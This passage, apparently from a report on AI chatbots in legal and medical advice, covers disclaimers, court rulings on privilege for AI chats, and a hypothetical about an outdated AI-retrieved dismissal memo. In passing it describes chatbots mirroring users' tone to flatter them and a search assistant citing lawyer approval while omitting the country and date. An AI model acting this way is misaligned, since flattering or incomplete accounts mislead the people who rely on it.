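Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, but they did not test whether reading one changes what people do. There is little other evidence. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. These studies mostly recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did. In the legal experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, people who knew that advice came from AI were about as willing to act on it as on a lawyer's.

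A standard disclaimer probably does little, because it appears on every answer and so cannot help a reader tell wrong answers from right ones. She can follow it every time, which makes the chatbot useless to her, or ignore it every time. A specific warning, such as "This depends on whether your landlord is a council", is more useful because it gives her something to check. The colour-coded warnings that helped doctors in the trial described earlier also varied from case to case. A proper test would give people answers that include some planted errors, with a standard disclaimer, a specific warning or neither, and count how many people checked before acting.

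### When a prosecutor reads the chat

A disclaimer can matter in court even if no user notices it. Bradley Heppner, an executive whom US prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when it searched his home.

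Heppner's lawyers argued that two rules protected the documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, though courts disagree about whether a lawyer must have been involved. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), the court rejected both arguments. Claude is not a lawyer, and the exchanges were not confidential under Anthropic's privacy policy. The judge also concluded that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude. Part of the evidence was Claude's reply, when prosecutors asked, that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice. The opinion does not record whether Heppner ever saw such a message.

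Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but this could not make them privileged after the fact. Judge Rakoff wrote that Heppner had also given up the protection for any privileged information from his lawyers that he had typed into Claude. If the lawyers had directed him to use Claude, the judge added, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer hires to help with a case.

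Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and say it threatens the access to legal services that AI can offer. They argue that its reasoning would also strip privilege from a defendant who used an AI translator. This objection is strong because it is generally accepted that a client can bring a human interpreter to a meeting without losing confidentiality.

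Judges in several civil cases have ruled the other way. The Michigan ruling in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, described earlier, relied on the work-product doctrine, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*. A Colorado court agreed in March. In June, Fischer (2026) blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account in *Assini v Hayward*. Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* explains that the New York state judge followed the Colorado ruling, which had declined to follow *Heppner* because it was a criminal case. The law firm Jones Walker reports that a Texas business court protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations the day before the New York ruling. But the litigant still had to disclose which of the other side's documents had gone into the tool, as Kelly, Pencook and colleagues (2026) note in *Everything's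 Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*.

These rulings help people who are already in a lawsuit or preparing for one. An American who asks a chatbot about her lease when she expects no dispute probably has neither protection if one arises later. Her landlord's lawyer may then be able to read what she wrote only for herself.

Users can also break a confidentiality rule while believing they have sent nothing to anyone. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a 2 December decision in a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who represents himself. The court had barred anyone from putting Airbnb's confidential files into an AI tool without first certifying safeguards in writing. Tillman gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing the files and argued that he had uploaded nothing, since they stayed on his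 own drive. The judge held that giving access was enough to break the order.

### Clients who arrive with an AI analysis

Cooke (2026), in *Your client has already asked AI. Use it*, imagines an employer in Western Australia who hands her lawyer 11 pages of chatbot analysis of a former employee's unfair dismissal claim. According to the analysis, the claim is groundless and she should contest it on principle. She is certain of this but mistaken about two of the three main points.

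*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) describes firms in Ohio and Ontario that now ask new clients whether and how they use AI, and cover the subject in their engagement letters. Some clients of the Ohio firm had shared their financial records with a chatbot, and some expected the outcome it had given them even when their lawyer disagreed.

Cooke advises lawyers to read the client's chatbot printout because it shows what the client fears and hopes for. General chatbots tend to mirror the user's tone, so an angry employer gets an angry analysis. The lawyer can correct the legal errors, but she should also ask what the client typed. Any facts missing from the analysis are probably missing from the question too, and after *Heppner* she needs to know whether the client pasted in any of the lawyer's letters.

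Cooke also cites preliminary research suggesting that 40 to 50% of applicants in Australian dismissal and related disputes use AI to prepare their claims. The tribunal's president says this is the main reason its workload has risen by more than 70% over three years. The rise in workload is better evidence of strain than a count of AI-written filings, but the link to AI is one official's explanation, and some of the extra claims may be good ones that people would once have abandoned.

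### A memo travels from Leeds to Leipzig

Suppose that in November 2026 a company's HR manager in Leeds wants to dismiss an employee for poor performance after 14 months. An AI system drafts a memo stating that the employee has too little service for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, that the company doesn't have to consult anyone first, and that one week's notice by email is enough. An English solicitor reads the employee's contract, confirms that she has made no complaint of discrimination or wrongdoing, and approves the memo, which is correct.

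In November 2027 a manager in the company's Leipzig office, which has 40 staff and a works council, wants to dismiss an employee who has also been there for 14 months. She asks the company's AI search assistant, which finds the memo and replies that staff with under two years' service cannot claim unfair dismissal. It adds that a lawyer has approved this, but leaves out the country, the date and the solicitor's checks.

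All four points are wrong in Leipzig. German law protects employees against unfair dismissal after six months in workplaces with more than ten staff. The employer must consult the works council first, or the dismissal is void. Notice is normally at least four weeks. A dismissal sent by email is void because the law requires a signature on paper. The employee would still have her job, and the company might owe her wages for the time it took to discover the mistake.

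The first point would no longer be true in Leeds either. Britain's qualifying period for unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months on 1 January 2027, about six weeks after the solicitor approved the memo.

### What a label should carry

A label that travelled with the memo could have stopped this, provided that it recorded what the approval depended on.

| Field | Entry on the Leeds memo | Leipzig, a year later |
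|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to dismiss one employee for poor performance | A different employee |
| Reader | HR manager with a solicitor to call | Office manager with no legal support |
| Place | England | Germany |
| Date | Law as of 16 November 2026 | A year out of date |
| Assumptions | 14 months' service; no complaints; contract allows notice by email | Nobody has checked |
| Reviewer | Named English solicitor, who read the contract and the file | Not qualified in German law |
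| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | Passed |

An approved text's expiry date should be based on the next change in the law that the reviewer knows about. When she knows of none, the date should depend on the stakes. If a rule has a 4% chance of changing in any year, the chance that an approved text is out of date passes 0.5%, the charity's break-even error rate for reviewing housing advice, after about six and a half weeks. It takes more than three years to reach 13%, the break-even rate for parking charges. The charity could therefore leave a parking template alone for years, but should have someone confirm the housing rules every month or two.

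An AI output should get a fresh review if the place, person or purpose changes, if its expiry date passes, or if one of its assumptions turns out to be false. Someone should also compare any summary, translation or extract with the original before others rely on it. Correcting a typing error doesn't need a review, nor does forwarding the memo to a director who is making the same decision about the same employee.

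A fresh review can sometimes reuse earlier work. If the Leeds manager had wanted to dismiss a second employee in December 2026, the solicitor could have kept the legal analysis and checked only the new facts. For Leipzig, a German lawyer would do better to write a new memo, because none of the old memo's legal points apply there.

### Where labels fail

Labels are easy to lose. Someone may copy two paragraphs into an email without the label box at the top, or an AI search tool may retrieve only the passage that matches a question, as in Leipzig. An organisation can reduce this risk by storing the label as data that its software reads, so that the assistant won't quote an expired memo or use an English memo to answer a German question. The label then works as a review gate, but only inside the organisation's own systems.

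A reviewer can also only list assumptions she has noticed. The English solicitor might not think to write "the company has no works council", because few British companies have one. An expiry date doesn't protect against changes that nobody foresaw. And a label with a solicitor's name on it may make a memo seem more authoritative than it is, especially to a reader who skips the other fields.

It is also uncertain how many people would read a label. The weak evidence for disclaimers is a reason for doubt, although a label that names a country and a date is much more specific than "consult a professional". A company could test this cheaply by asking managers to answer questions from a mix of current and expired memos, half of them labelled, and counting how often they used the wrong memo.

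Some people will understand the label and use the memo anyway. If the Leipzig manager has no lawyer to ask and has to act by Friday, she will know from the "expired" label that the memo may be wrong, but she will have nothing better to use. The label needs to name someone who can review the memo again, and that person needs the time to do it.
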